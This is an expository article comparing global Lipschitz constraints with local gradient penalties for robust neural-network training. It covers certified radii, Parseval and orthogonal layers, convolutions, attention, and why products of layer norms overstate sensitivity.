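# Global Lipschitz constraints and local sensitivity penalties in robust training

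## Sensitivity, margins and certificates: the quantities being compared

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A small change to the input changes the scores, sometimes enough to change the prediction. Robust training methods try to keep the prediction fixed under such changes, and some do this by making the network less sensitive to its input. Global constraints limit how fast the scores can change anywhere in the input space, usually by restricting the weights of every layer. Local penalties add a term to the training loss that penalizes large gradients at the training examples. Both make the function smoother in some sense, but they control different quantities, so what can be proved about a new input depends on which one is used.

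### Adversarial examples and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to high dimension. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays invisible.

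The literature mostly measures the size of a perturbation in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 ball of radius ε around an input contains every input within Euclidean distance ε of it. The ℓ∞ ball contains every input in which no coordinate differs by more than ε. An ℓ∞ perturbation can change all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by ε, giving it a Euclidean length of 28ε, so radii in the two norms cannot be compared directly.

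An attack searches such a ball for an input with a higher loss (the error measure that training minimises). The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step, from x to x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)), where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial example. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

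Adversarial training trains a network on attacked inputs. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, it cut the error on FGSM examples to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form, the min-max problem of choosing weights that minimise the highest loss inside each example's ball, averaged over the training examples. PGD approximates this highest loss, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

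### Three measures of sensitivity

Write F for the function from an input to its vector of class scores, and measure lengths in ℓ2.

- The **global Lipschitz constant** is the smallest L for which ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs.
- The **local Lipschitz constant** is the same quantity with both inputs restricted to a stated region, usually a ball around one input.
- The **pointwise gradient norm** is the size of the derivative at one single input. For a single number, such as the loss, that is the length of the gradient. For the score vector it is the spectral norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives), meaning its largest singular value, or the most it can stretch a vector.

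All three are related through derivatives. Over a convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian norm. The change in F from x to x′ is the integral of the Jacobian along the straight line between them, so it cannot exceed the distance times the largest Jacobian norm on the line. A small enough step in the worst direction, from a point where the Jacobian norm is near its supremum, changes F by nearly the supremum times the length of the step. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that convexity matters because the line has to stay inside the region. Networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), also have kinks where no derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that the equality still holds if one uses, at a kink, the limits of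 the Jacobians at nearby smooth points together with all weighted averages of those limits.

A supremum over a larger set can only be larger, so:

global constant ≥ local constant over a ball around x ≥ gradient norm at x

These quantities can differ greatly. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units, f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 0.1) + 50·max(0, x − 3). Its gradient at x = 0 is zero, its local Lipschitz constant between −0.5 and 0.5 is 2, and its global constant is 52. The gradient at zero does not reflect the slope that starts at 0.1, while the global constant is the slope beyond x = 3, which may not matter to someone who cares only about inputs near zero. In practice, global constraints limit the layerwise bound, which is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and is about 71 here.

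Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) object to the global Lipschitz constant in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between classes, so the regions of sharp change alone determine the global constant. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) similarly objects that the global constant must cover distant pairs of inputs and can miss how the network behaves near any one input.

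Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that an attack of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the local Lipschitz constant of the loss over the ball of radius ε around the input. This bound makes the local constant the natural quantity to train on, but it is hard to compute. The gradient at one input takes a single backward pass, whereas Jordan and Dimakis proved, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of a ReLU network's local constant in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

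### From a margin to a certificate

The margin M(x) is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. Together with a Lipschitz constant, it gives a short proof that the prediction is stable.

Let y be the predicted class and j any rival. Add a perturbation δ to the input. The score vector then moves by some vector Δ, whose length is at most L·‖δ‖. The gap between the two classes, F_y − F_j, changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. For a Δ of given length, this difference is largest when all the movement goes into those two coordinates, in equal amounts and opposite directions. Each coordinate then moves by ‖Δ‖/√2, and the gap changes by √2·‖Δ‖. So no rival can gain more than √2·L·‖δ‖ on the predicted class, and the prediction cannot change as long as

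‖δ‖ < M(x) / (√2·L)

The right-hand side is a certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one forward pass, since the margin can be read from the output. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives the version for other norms. For ℓ∞, the factor √2 becomes 2, and L is measured in ℓ∞ as well. Replacing L with an upper bound keeps the certificate valid but shrinks the radius in proportion to the looseness of the bound.

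Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate instead uses local information from a ball of radius R around x. For each rival class j, it divides the gap F_y − F_j at x by the largest gradient norm of that gap anywhere in the ball. The prediction is safe up to a distance equal to the smallest of these ratios or R, whichever is smaller. The cap at R is needed because the gradients inside the ball carry no information about what lies beyond it.

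The gradient at x alone does not provide such a certificate. Dividing the margin by the norm of that gradient gives a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, but this estimate can fail completely. For example, if the function f above were the amount by which a rival class gains, the estimated distance at zero would be infinite.

A large margin alone does not make a prediction robust. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first, a ResNet-56, is a standard convolutional network with no Lipschitz constraint. Its margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The second is a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its global Lipschitz constant is at most one, and its certified radius at the same image is about 0.24.

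By the same formula, a radius of 0.24 with L = 1 corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. The ResNet's margin falls by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, so its global Lipschitz constant is at least about 100. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten and leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant bears on robustness. The plot covers a single image and a single two-dimensional slice through the input space, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how networks behave on average.

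### Certified and empirical robustness

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, because a certificate may fail to cover an input that is in fact safe, and at most the empirical accuracy, because an attack may miss a perturbation that causes a misclassification.

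The interval can be wide. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of 0.012, while the median adversarial perturbation that their attack found had length 0.97. The truth lay somewhere in that eightyfold range. After they trained the same architecture to have large margins relative to its Lipschitz bound, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, and the perturbations found by the attack were typically only 1.72 times as long as the certified radius. (In ℓ∞ terms, 1.02 corresponds to a guarantee of just 0.036 per pixel.)

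Attacks can overstate the robustness of networks trained to have small gradients. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) warn that the loss of a ReLU network can rise steeply a short distance from a point where its gradient is small. An attack that follows gradients then finds nothing, and the network looks safer than it is. Finlay and Oberman therefore also tested their own networks with gradient-free attacks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found no outlying loss values, but they acknowledged that isolated worse points could still exist. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under PGD in 2017. The best empirical figure on that dataset is now 74%, according to Brau and colleagues, though neither figure is certified.

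Neither a certificate nor a failed attack shows that the original prediction was right. Wu and colleagues call an example robust if the network classifies it correctly and gives the same prediction throughout the ball. A classifier that always returns the same label is perfectly stable but useless, so both approaches to reducing sensitivity keep the ordinary classification loss and add something to it.

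### The two training problems

Let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the training examples, ℓ the loss, and W₁, …, W_K the weight matrices of the layers. A typical global constraint leads to this problem:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖W_k‖ ≤ c for every layer k

A typical local penalty leads to this one:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓ ℓ(F(xᵢ), yᵢ)‖²

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) states the constrained problem for several norms; here ‖W_k‖ is the spectral norm. Common activation functions, including ReLU, have a Lipschitz constant of at most one, so if each ‖W_k‖ is at most c, a plain chain of K layers has a global constant of at most c^K. Every solution therefore has a known bound that can be used in the certificate, and with c = 1 that bound is one. Some methods enforce the limit exactly,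 while others only encourage it through a penalty on the weights.

The penalised problem is Finlay and Oberman's objective, up to a factor of one half in λ. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls penalties of this type "a very old idea"; Drucker and LeCun used one in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, long before adversarial examples became a concern. Hein and Andriushchenko penalise the gradients of differences between class scores instead of the gradient of the loss, which brings the penalty closer to the quantity in their certificate, but they still evaluate it only at the training points.

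A global constraint bounds a supremum, whereas the penalty reduces an average. Suppose that 99 training examples have a gradient norm of 0.1 and one has a norm of 5. The root mean square is about 0.5, a tenth of the worst value, and training may well leave the largest norm high if reducing it would lower accuracy too much elsewhere. The constraint also holds over the whole input space, including regions that contain no images, while the penalty involves only the n training inputs.

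Replacing the average with a maximum would remove only one of these differences. In *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) define an objective with both an average gradient norm and a true Lipschitz constant, each taken over the whole domain. Their implementation takes the average and the maximum over the examples in a training batch, because only those gradients are available. They warn that even the maximum over all the training data can grossly underestimate the real constant, since the steepest point may lie between the examples.

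## How a whole-network constraint is imposed

The product of the layers' spectral norms limits a network's sensitivity at every input. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) shows this for ReLU networks. Near any given input, a layer of ReLU units acts as a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, which cannot lengthen a vector. The spectral norm of the network's Jacobian is therefore at most the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_K‖, whichever units are active.

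The methods below differ in how strictly they limit those factors. The loosest penalize large norms during training, and the strictest build each layer so that its norm cannot exceed one.

### Penalising the spectral norm

Yoshida and Miyato add one term to the training loss:

(λ/2) · Σ_k σ₁(W_k)²

Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For one matrix W, the gradient of the penalty is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where v₁ is the unit vector that W stretches most and u₁ is the unit vector in the direction of Wv₁. A gradient step of size η on the penalty multiplies σ₁ by 1 − ηλ and leaves the other singular values unchanged. Weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, shrinks all the singular values by that factor. Yoshida and Miyato argue that weight decay can therefore lose information about the input that their penalty would keep.

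Computing all the singular values at every training step would be slow, so they estimate σ₁ by power iteration:

1. Start from a random vector v.
2. Compute u = Wv and scale u to length one.
3. Compute v = Wᵀu. The length of v is the estimate of σ₁. Scale v to length one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Each round multiplies v's component along the second singular direction, relative to the first, by (σ₂/σ₁)², so v turns towards v₁. For a matrix with singular values 1.2 and 0.8 and a start halfway between the two directions, the first three estimates of σ₁ are 1.09, 1.17 and 1.19, all slightly too low. The weights change little between training steps, so Yoshida and Miyato keep v from the previous step and run one round per step, which they found sufficient.

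Training stops shrinking a layer's norm once further shrinking would raise the classification loss by more than it lowers the λ-weighted penalty. The final norms therefore depend on the data and the architecture as well as on λ. Small differences in the norms compound over the layers. Twenty layers of norm 1.1 give a bound of 6.7, while twenty of norm 1.5 give about 3,300. One can compute this bound after training and use it in a certificate, but the penalty does not guarantee that it will be small enough to be useful.

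Yoshida and Miyato wanted to improve accuracy on new data and did not test their networks against attacks. A densely connected convolutional network trained in batches of 4,096 images reached 69.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) with their penalty and 67.1% with weight decay. Weight decay did slightly better when the batch size was 64.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, aimed at robustness directly, and they pushed all the singular values towards one instead of only shrinking the largest. Their penalty on each hidden layer is

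(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

which is zero when W preserves length. (If W has fewer rows than columns, the condition becomes WWᵀ = I. The rows are then orthonormal, and mathematicians call such a matrix a Parseval tight frame.) Minimising this term fully after every training step would cost too much. Cisse and colleagues take one gradient step on it after each ordinary update, with β absorbing a constant factor:

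W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The step leaves the singular vectors of W as they are and sends each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 0.5, the two values from the earlier example move as follows:

- 0.8 becomes 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.944
- 1.2 becomes 1.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.728 = 0.936

The larger value overshoots and lands below one. A second step brings them to 0.995 and 0.994.

Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 on the CIFAR datasets, and at that setting one step moves a singular value of 0.8 only to 0.80009. Near one, each step removes a fraction 2β of the remaining deviation, so halving it takes about 1,150 steps, or three passes through CIFAR-10 at their batch size. The classification loss also keeps pushing the weights elsewhere. How close the matrices get to orthonormal seems to depend on the set-up. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*,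 warn that they may end up far from it, and saw this happen on MNIST, though the penalty still had a useful regularising effect. Cisse and colleagues' histograms, for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, show singular values packed tightly around one.

A convolutional layer applies the same small weight matrix to every window of its input. If the windows are 2k + 1 positions wide, each input value appears in up to 2k + 1 of them, so cutting the input into windows can multiply its Euclidean length by up to √(2k + 1). Cisse and colleagues divide the layer's output by this factor. For a 3-by-3 window on an image, each value appears in up to nine windows, so the divisor is three.

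Parseval networks also change how residual networks (ResNets) combine a block's input x with its transformed value g(x). A standard ResNet adds the two. If g has a Lipschitz constant of one, the sum x + g(x) can have a constant of two, and a stack of twelve such blocks can have a constant of 4,096. Parseval networks instead use a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)g(x), whose constant is at most one. The weights are learned during training, and a projection after every update keeps them non-negative with a sum of one.

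Even if all of this held exactly, it would cover only the hidden layers. The last layer gets ordinary weight decay, which does not set a limit on its norm, so the Lipschitz bound for the whole network still depends on how training turns out.

### The tests of Parseval training

Cisse and colleagues trained wide ResNets (ResNets with more channels per layer) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They attacked them with FGSM alone. They measured the attack by its signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), so a lower number means a stronger attack: at 40 the perturbation has 1% of the image's length, and at 33 about 2.2%. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

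| | CIFAR-10, clean | at 50 | at 40 | at 33 | CIFAR-100, clean | at 40 | at 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.63 | 90.16 | 76.62 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Parseval network | 96.28 | 93.03 | 81.76 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| Ordinary network, adversarially trained | 95.49 | 91.17 | 86.75 | 84.87 | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |

The Parseval networks beat the ordinary ones in every column, without losing clean accuracy. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 40, where the Parseval network scored 55.41%, against 44.62% for the ordinary one, and nearly matched adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the advantage shrank as the attack got stronger. At a ratio of 33 the Parseval network scored 69.10% and the ordinary one 67.21%, while the adversarially trained network was almost sixteen points ahead of the Parseval one. On SVHN the Parseval network led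 the ordinary one by less than one point at ratios of both 40 and 33. Cisse and colleagues concluded that Parseval training protects the area close to each example and that adversarial training helps further out.

That reading is based on a one-step attack, which misses any increase in the loss that starts a short distance from the image or can be reached only by changing direction. The results for the adversarially trained networks are open to the same doubt, because those networks were both trained and tested on one-step attacks. Cisse and colleagues also did not report certified radii.

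Tsuzuku and colleagues later repeated the SVHN set-up with a stronger attack, the optimisation-based method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, run for 100 iterations. Each row is for one Euclidean size of perturbation, and the entries are accuracies in per cent:

| Perturbation | Weight decay | Parseval | Spectral-norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
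| None | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 | 96.38 |
| 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 | 86.90 |
| 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 | 55.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 17.69 |

Neither Parseval training nor the spectral-norm penalty gives a clear benefit over plain weight decay here. The comparison covers one dataset and one architecture, but Cisse and colleagues had used the same architecture for their own SVHN results.

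Tsuzuku and colleagues blame batch normalisation, a standard component that divides each channel by its standard deviation over the data and multiplies it by a learned factor. If the weights of the layer before it are halved, the standard deviation halves too and the division restores the old output, so the weight norm falls without changing the function. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) likewise does not count Parseval training as strict enforcement, because the method does not account for batch normalisation and uses a very small β.

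Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues' own method, includes batch normalisation in its bound L. Before computing the loss, it adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius that the user wants to certify. The network can then reach a low loss only if its margins are large relative to L. More than half of the SVHN test images received a certified radius above 0.029, which none of the other three methods achieved, but clean accuracy fell by about two points.

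*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reported that Parseval networks were also less robust than a kernel classifier trained under a limit on its Lipschitz constant. A kernel classifier is not a deep network; it scores an input by its similarity to stored examples.

### Layers built to stay within the bound

In a stricter approach, the optimiser adjusts an unconstrained parameter matrix θ instead of the layer's weights, and a fixed formula Φ turns θ into a weight matrix W = Φ(θ) whose spectral norm is at most one for every θ. Training differentiates through Φ, so ordinary gradient descent still works. After training, one can usually compute W once and store it.

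Spectral normalisation is the simplest such formula. It divides θ by its largest singular value, estimated by power iteration, so the bound is only as exact as that estimate. Singular values of 1.2 and 0.8 become 1 and 0.67, and the smaller value shrinks part of the gradient during backpropagation. Later layers cannot reverse this, because a layer with norm at most one can shorten the gradient but not lengthen it. If each of twenty layers keeps 90% of the gradient's length, 12% is left at the input, and the network is much flatter than its bound allows. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, identify this loss as the main obstacle to building networks from 1-Lipschitz layers.

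Anil and colleagues compared the alternatives on a task whose ideal solution is a cone with slope one everywhere. Networks with three hidden layers of 512 units learned faster and approximated the cone better when all the singular values were one than under spectral normalisation. The gap widened as the input dimension increased. Spectral normalisation allows all the singular values to equal one, but training rarely produced this result.

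Orthogonal layers have this property by construction. (The activation function must preserve length too, so these networks replace ReLU with functions such as GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values.) One way to obtain an orthogonal matrix is Björck iteration, which repeats the step

W ← (3/2)W − (1/2)WWᵀW

This is the Parseval update with β = 0.5. Anil and colleagues apply it inside the forward pass, so the classification loss is computed with the corrected matrix, whereas Parseval training corrects the weights afterwards. They first rescale θ so that no singular value exceeds one, which guarantees convergence. Two or three iterations per pass were enough during training, and they used fifteen or more at the end to tighten the final bound.

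Other formulas start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix θ can be made into one by setting A = θ − θᵀ. The matrix exponential exp(A) is then orthogonal, because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In two dimensions, A contains a single free number t, and exp(A) rotates the plane by the angle t. The Cayley transform also produces an orthogonal matrix from A, using one matrix inversion instead of the infinite series that defines exp(A).

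Brau and colleagues collect the formulas in current use, among them these:

| Construction | Weight matrix | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ / σ₁(θ) | Largest is 1 |
| Björck iteration | Limit of the step above, started from θ | All 1 |
| Matrix exponential | exp(A) | All 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | All 1 |
| Polar factor | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | All 1 |
| Block reflection | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, with θ taller than it is wide | All 1 |
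| Almost-orthogonal layer | θD^(−1/2), with D as described below | At most 1 |

The almost-orthogonal layer rescales its weight matrix θ to θD^(−1/2), which takes no iteration and no inverse of a full matrix. D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ is then at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and a symmetric matrix with that property has no negative eigenvalues. So ‖θv‖² ≤ vᵀDv for every v, and substituting D^(−1/2)v for v shows that the rescaled matrix cannot lengthen any vector. If the columns of θ are already perpendicular, the rescaling gives them length one and the result is orthonormal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that such layers end up nearly orthogonal after training, although the construction does not require it.

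Residual blocks can be 1-Lipschitz without the averaging used in Parseval networks. The convex potential layer, which Meunier and colleagues proposed in 2022, computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b)

The block's Jacobian is I − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀSθ, where S is a diagonal matrix with ones for active units and zeros for inactive ones. The eigenvalues of θᵀSθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the block cannot stretch distances in any direction. The minus sign is essential because with a plus sign the eigenvalues could reach 3.

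One faulty component invalidates the bound for the whole network. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) assembled these layers in a software library and tested the Jacobian of each one numerically. They found that a published activation function, meant to be 1-Lipschitz, lacked a factor of 1/√2 and so had a Lipschitz constant of √2. Twenty such activations in a row would raise the provable bound from 1 to 1,024. Their library also replaces batch normalisation with a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, since subtracting a constant cannot increase the distance between inputs.

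### Why convolutions are harder

The weight matrix of a dense layer is its linear map, but the weights of a convolutional layer form a small kernel that the layer applies at every position. With 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image, a 3-by-3 kernel has 36,864 weights, while its linear map is a 65,536-by-65,536 matrix. Applying the Cayley transform or Björck iteration to that matrix would take far too much computation, and the result would generally no longer be a convolution with a 3-by-3 kernel.

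Early methods reshaped the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and controlled the norm of that matrix rather than the norm of the convolution. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the convolution's norm lies between the reshaped norm and √n times it, where n is the number of windows that share an input value. For a 3-by-3 kernel, √n is three, so Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, which uses the reshaped norm, can understate the layer's norm by up to a factor of three. Parseval networks always divide by three, even when a smaller divisor would satisfy the constraint. Li and colleagues object that this biases training towards convolutions that are less sensitive to their input than the constraint requires.

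Exactly orthogonal convolutions exist, but they are limited. Hu and colleagues prove that if the kernel is small relative to the image and the image wraps around at the edges, a single-channel convolution preserves length only when its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a layer can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign. Averaging neighbouring pixels does not preserve length, because it removes any pattern that alternates between them. An orthogonal convolution that does more than shift the image or change its sign must mix channels.

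Li and colleagues build orthogonal convolutions out of such shifts. Each step uses a subspace of the channel space. At every position, it leaves the part of the channel vector inside the subspace in place and moves the perpendicular part one position along. Because the two parts are perpendicular, recombining them after the move preserves total length. Alternating horizontal and vertical steps produces kernels of any size.

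Gradient descent cannot change the dimension of each subspace gradually, because the dimension is a whole number. The set of orthogonal convolutions is split into disconnected pieces, and training stays in the piece where it began. For 2-by-2 kernels with n channels, there are at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels. Li and colleagues showed that a single piece with 2n channels can represent every convolution that their construction yields with n channels, though this takes four times as many parameters. The construction still misses some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

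The matrix exponential avoids the subspaces. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, start from any kernel M, flip it in both spatial directions, swap its input and output channels and subtract the result from M. The linear map J of the new kernel L is skew-symmetric, so exp(J) is orthogonal. They never write exp(J) down as a matrix. Writing L∗x for the convolution of the input x with L, they compute

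x + L∗x + (L∗L∗x)/2! + (L∗L∗L∗x)/3! + …

and stop after a fixed number of terms. They prove that stopping after k terms causes an error of at most ‖J‖^k/k!. With twelve terms and ‖J‖ no larger than 1.8, the error is below 0.0000025, so twenty such layers could raise the bound by only about 0.00005. Singla and Feizi's 20-layer network took 54.6% less time to train on CIFAR-10 than the same network with Li and colleagues' layers. But twelve terms require eleven convolutions, and the original method repeats them for every input, even after training. Boissin and colleagues' version computes the combined kernel once per weight update and stores it.

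A third option is to constrain the convolution in the frequency domain. The Fourier transform turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, with one row and one column per channel. The transform preserves length when suitably scaled, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has norm at most one. Any formula from the table, adapted to complex numbers, can then constrain each matrix separately. Transforming the result back would give a kernel as large as the image, so these layers stay in the frequency domain and compute a forward and an inverse transform on every pass.

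### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt, an architecture by Hu and colleagues, starts with orthogonal weight matrices, and the optimiser updates them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. It does not use a formula to compute the weights from other parameters, and it has no convolutions.

Suppose X is an orthogonal weight matrix and G is the gradient of the loss. An ordinary gradient step, X − ηG with learning rate η, would break orthogonality. Hu and colleagues remove the part of G that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, leaving G − X·(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2. From this they form a small skew-symmetric matrix A, proportional to η, and replace X with X·exp(A). Since X and exp(A) are both orthogonal, their product is too.

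Matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but large networks train with small learning rates, so A is usually tiny. When its Frobenius norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 instead. It adds one or two more terms for larger updates and computes the full exponential only when the norm exceeds 1. The approximation is very nearly orthogonal, since multiplying I + A + A²/2 by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, which differs from the identity by less than two millionths when the norm is below 0.05. But A⁴ has no negative eigenvalues, so the errors don't cancel and the singular values of X gradually rise above 1. To correct this, Hu and colleagues compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ at the end of every epoch and reset X to UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

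According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet found a comparable update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt instead exchanges information between neighbouring positions by shifting channels. An orthogonal matrix R first mixes the channels. Some groups of channels then move one position left, right, up or down while the rest stay in place, and Rᵀ applies the inverse mixing. This amounts to Li and colleagues' splitting and moving in several directions at once, and R is an ordinary square matrix that the optimiser can update. The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged, and the final pooling step takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions. Neither can increase the distance between two inputs.

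The design suits current hardware because nearly all of its computation is matrix multiplication. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a LipNeXt model with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data on eight H100 processors, while a frequency-domain network with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. Hu and colleagues have trained models with up to two billion parameters and report higher certified accuracy than earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on nearly all of their benchmarks.

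### Attention has no global constant

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, cannot use these constructions without changing attention, their central operation. An attention layer takes a sequence of token vectors and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them, after a linear map. In standard dot-product attention, the weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to the exponential of a product of the two. Because both the weights and the values being averaged depend on the input, bounding the layer's matrices does not bound its slope.

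A case with three tokens shows how this happens. Let each token be a single number, set all the learned matrices to one, and let the tokens be x, t and −t. The output for the first token is

(x·e^(x²) + t·e^(xt) − t·e^(−xt)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xt) + e^(−xt))

At x = 0, the three weights are equal and the output is zero. A slight increase in x shifts weight from −t to t, and the slope of the output at x = 0 is (1 + 2t²)/3. That is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the slope has no finite bound over the whole input space. If the tokens are bounded, the Lipschitz constant is finite, but it can grow with the square of their range.

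Brau and colleagues describe several ways to make transformers Lipschitz. One passes each of two tokens through its own linear map, then scores the pair by minus their squared distance instead of their product. This makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, scores pairs of tokens by a scaled cosine similarity. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides each token by its own standard deviation and so amplifies without limit as that deviation approaches zero. Researchers have mainly used these designs to stabilise training, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

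## Why the product of layer norms overstates sensitivity

The layerwise bound, the product of a network's layer norms, equals the global Lipschitz constant only if every layer stretches the same perturbation by the maximum amount. This rarely happens in networks trained in the ordinary way, and the shortfalls multiply across layers, so the bound becomes looser with depth.

### When the bound is exact

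The bound follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant, as Luo and colleagues show in a few lines. Let f have constant A and g have constant B. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ B·‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ A·B·‖x − x′‖

so applying f and then g has a constant of at most A·B. Adding one layer at a time extends this to the whole network, and activation functions with a constant of one leave the product unchanged.

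Each layer's inequality is tight for some pair of points, but rarely for the same pair. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Both have norm 2, so the product is 4. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state when the product of layer norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant. Each weight matrix stretches one input direction most. The activation must pass the resulting output on at full length, and in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. This must happen at every layer for the same input. A ReLU layer can do little to align these directions, because it only keeps coordinates or sets them to zero.

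The absolute value function shows how the bound fails. A ReLU network can compute it exactly with two units:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The first layer sends x to (x, −x), so its matrix is the column (1, −1), with norm √2. The second layer adds the two units, so its matrix is the row (1, 1), also with norm √2, and the product of the norms is 2. Only the first unit is active for positive x, where the slope is 1, and only the second is active for negative x, where the slope is −1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

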